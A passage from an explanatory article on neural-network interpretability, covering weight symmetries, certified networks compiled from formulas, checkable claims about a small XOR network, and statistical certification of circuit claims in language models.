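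But −2 is also −½ plus −1½, so the sum alone doesn't determine the components. A preference for simple components might determine them, if it gives the same answer before and after a symmetry is applied. Rescaling can change every weight into and out of a unit, and padding A changed the output weights from 1 and −2 to 3 and −5. A measure of simplicity that depends on these numbers could give different readings of networks that perform the same computation according to the hidden-state test.

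### Networks that come with a reading

Building the network from a formula avoids the search for a reading. Ghoukasian and Kratsios's training method learns a formula from part of a truth table and then compiles it into a network. The network comes with a certificate that lists the input bits and the formula for each part, and the units that compute each gate.

The certificate gives a meaning to small groups of units, but not necessarily to each unit. In the compiled OR gate, ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), neither unit computes OR on its own. The certificate avoids some of the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found, because the groups are known from the start.

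A network may have more than one valid reading, though. For two inputs, the compiled XOR gate contains the same two units as network A, so a reader could also describe it as "OR and not AND". The certificate guarantees that the network matches the formula, but not that the formula is right. In one test with 4,000 examples of a function that depended on 8 of 23 bits, the compiled network matched its formula exactly, but the formula was right on only about 61% of test inputs, and an ordinary trained network did better. With 15 bits, 1,000 examples and a setting that let each part of the formula use all 8 relevant bits, the compiled network reached 99.3% accuracy, compared with 72.7% for the ordinary one.

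Ghoukasian and Kratsios add that the certificate may not hold after further training. It holds only at the corners, and a gate whose inputs were exactly 0 or 1 may receive 0.9 after a few training steps. A margin like network A's can keep the truth table the same through small changes, but it doesn't guarantee that each gate keeps its meaning. Someone would have to check those meanings again with swaps.

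### What a reader can claim

For a network as small as A, a reader can state a claim in full and check every part of it:

- **Function:** at the four corners, A outputs 0, 1, 1 and 0. Four runs establish this, and extending the claim to the solid square takes a separate argument.
- **Values carried:** the hidden layer carries the number of ones but not which bit is 1. The groups of inputs show this.
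- **Values used:** when swaps combine hidden values from different inputs, the output follows "(x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)", with ½ as the threshold.
- **Symmetries:** all of this still holds after reordering, rescaling or invertible padding, if the map from units to variables changes accordingly.

Because of the last point, whether a claim holds for both A and its padded version can depend on its wording. "The second unit computes AND" is true of A but not of the padded version, whose last hidden layer has the units g₁ and g₂. "A linear combination of the hidden units computes AND" is true of both, since in the padded version 2g₂ − g₁ equals 0, 0, 0 and 1 on the four inputs.

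Nobody can test every input and every activation swap in a language model, so claims about large networks need statistics. He and colleagues work out how many interventions it takes to establish such a claim with a given risk of error. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, they certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits. A typical claim is that some set of at most k components has a success rate above a threshold when its activations are swapped. The claim remains true if another set works equally well. Halving the gap between the best set's success rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed.
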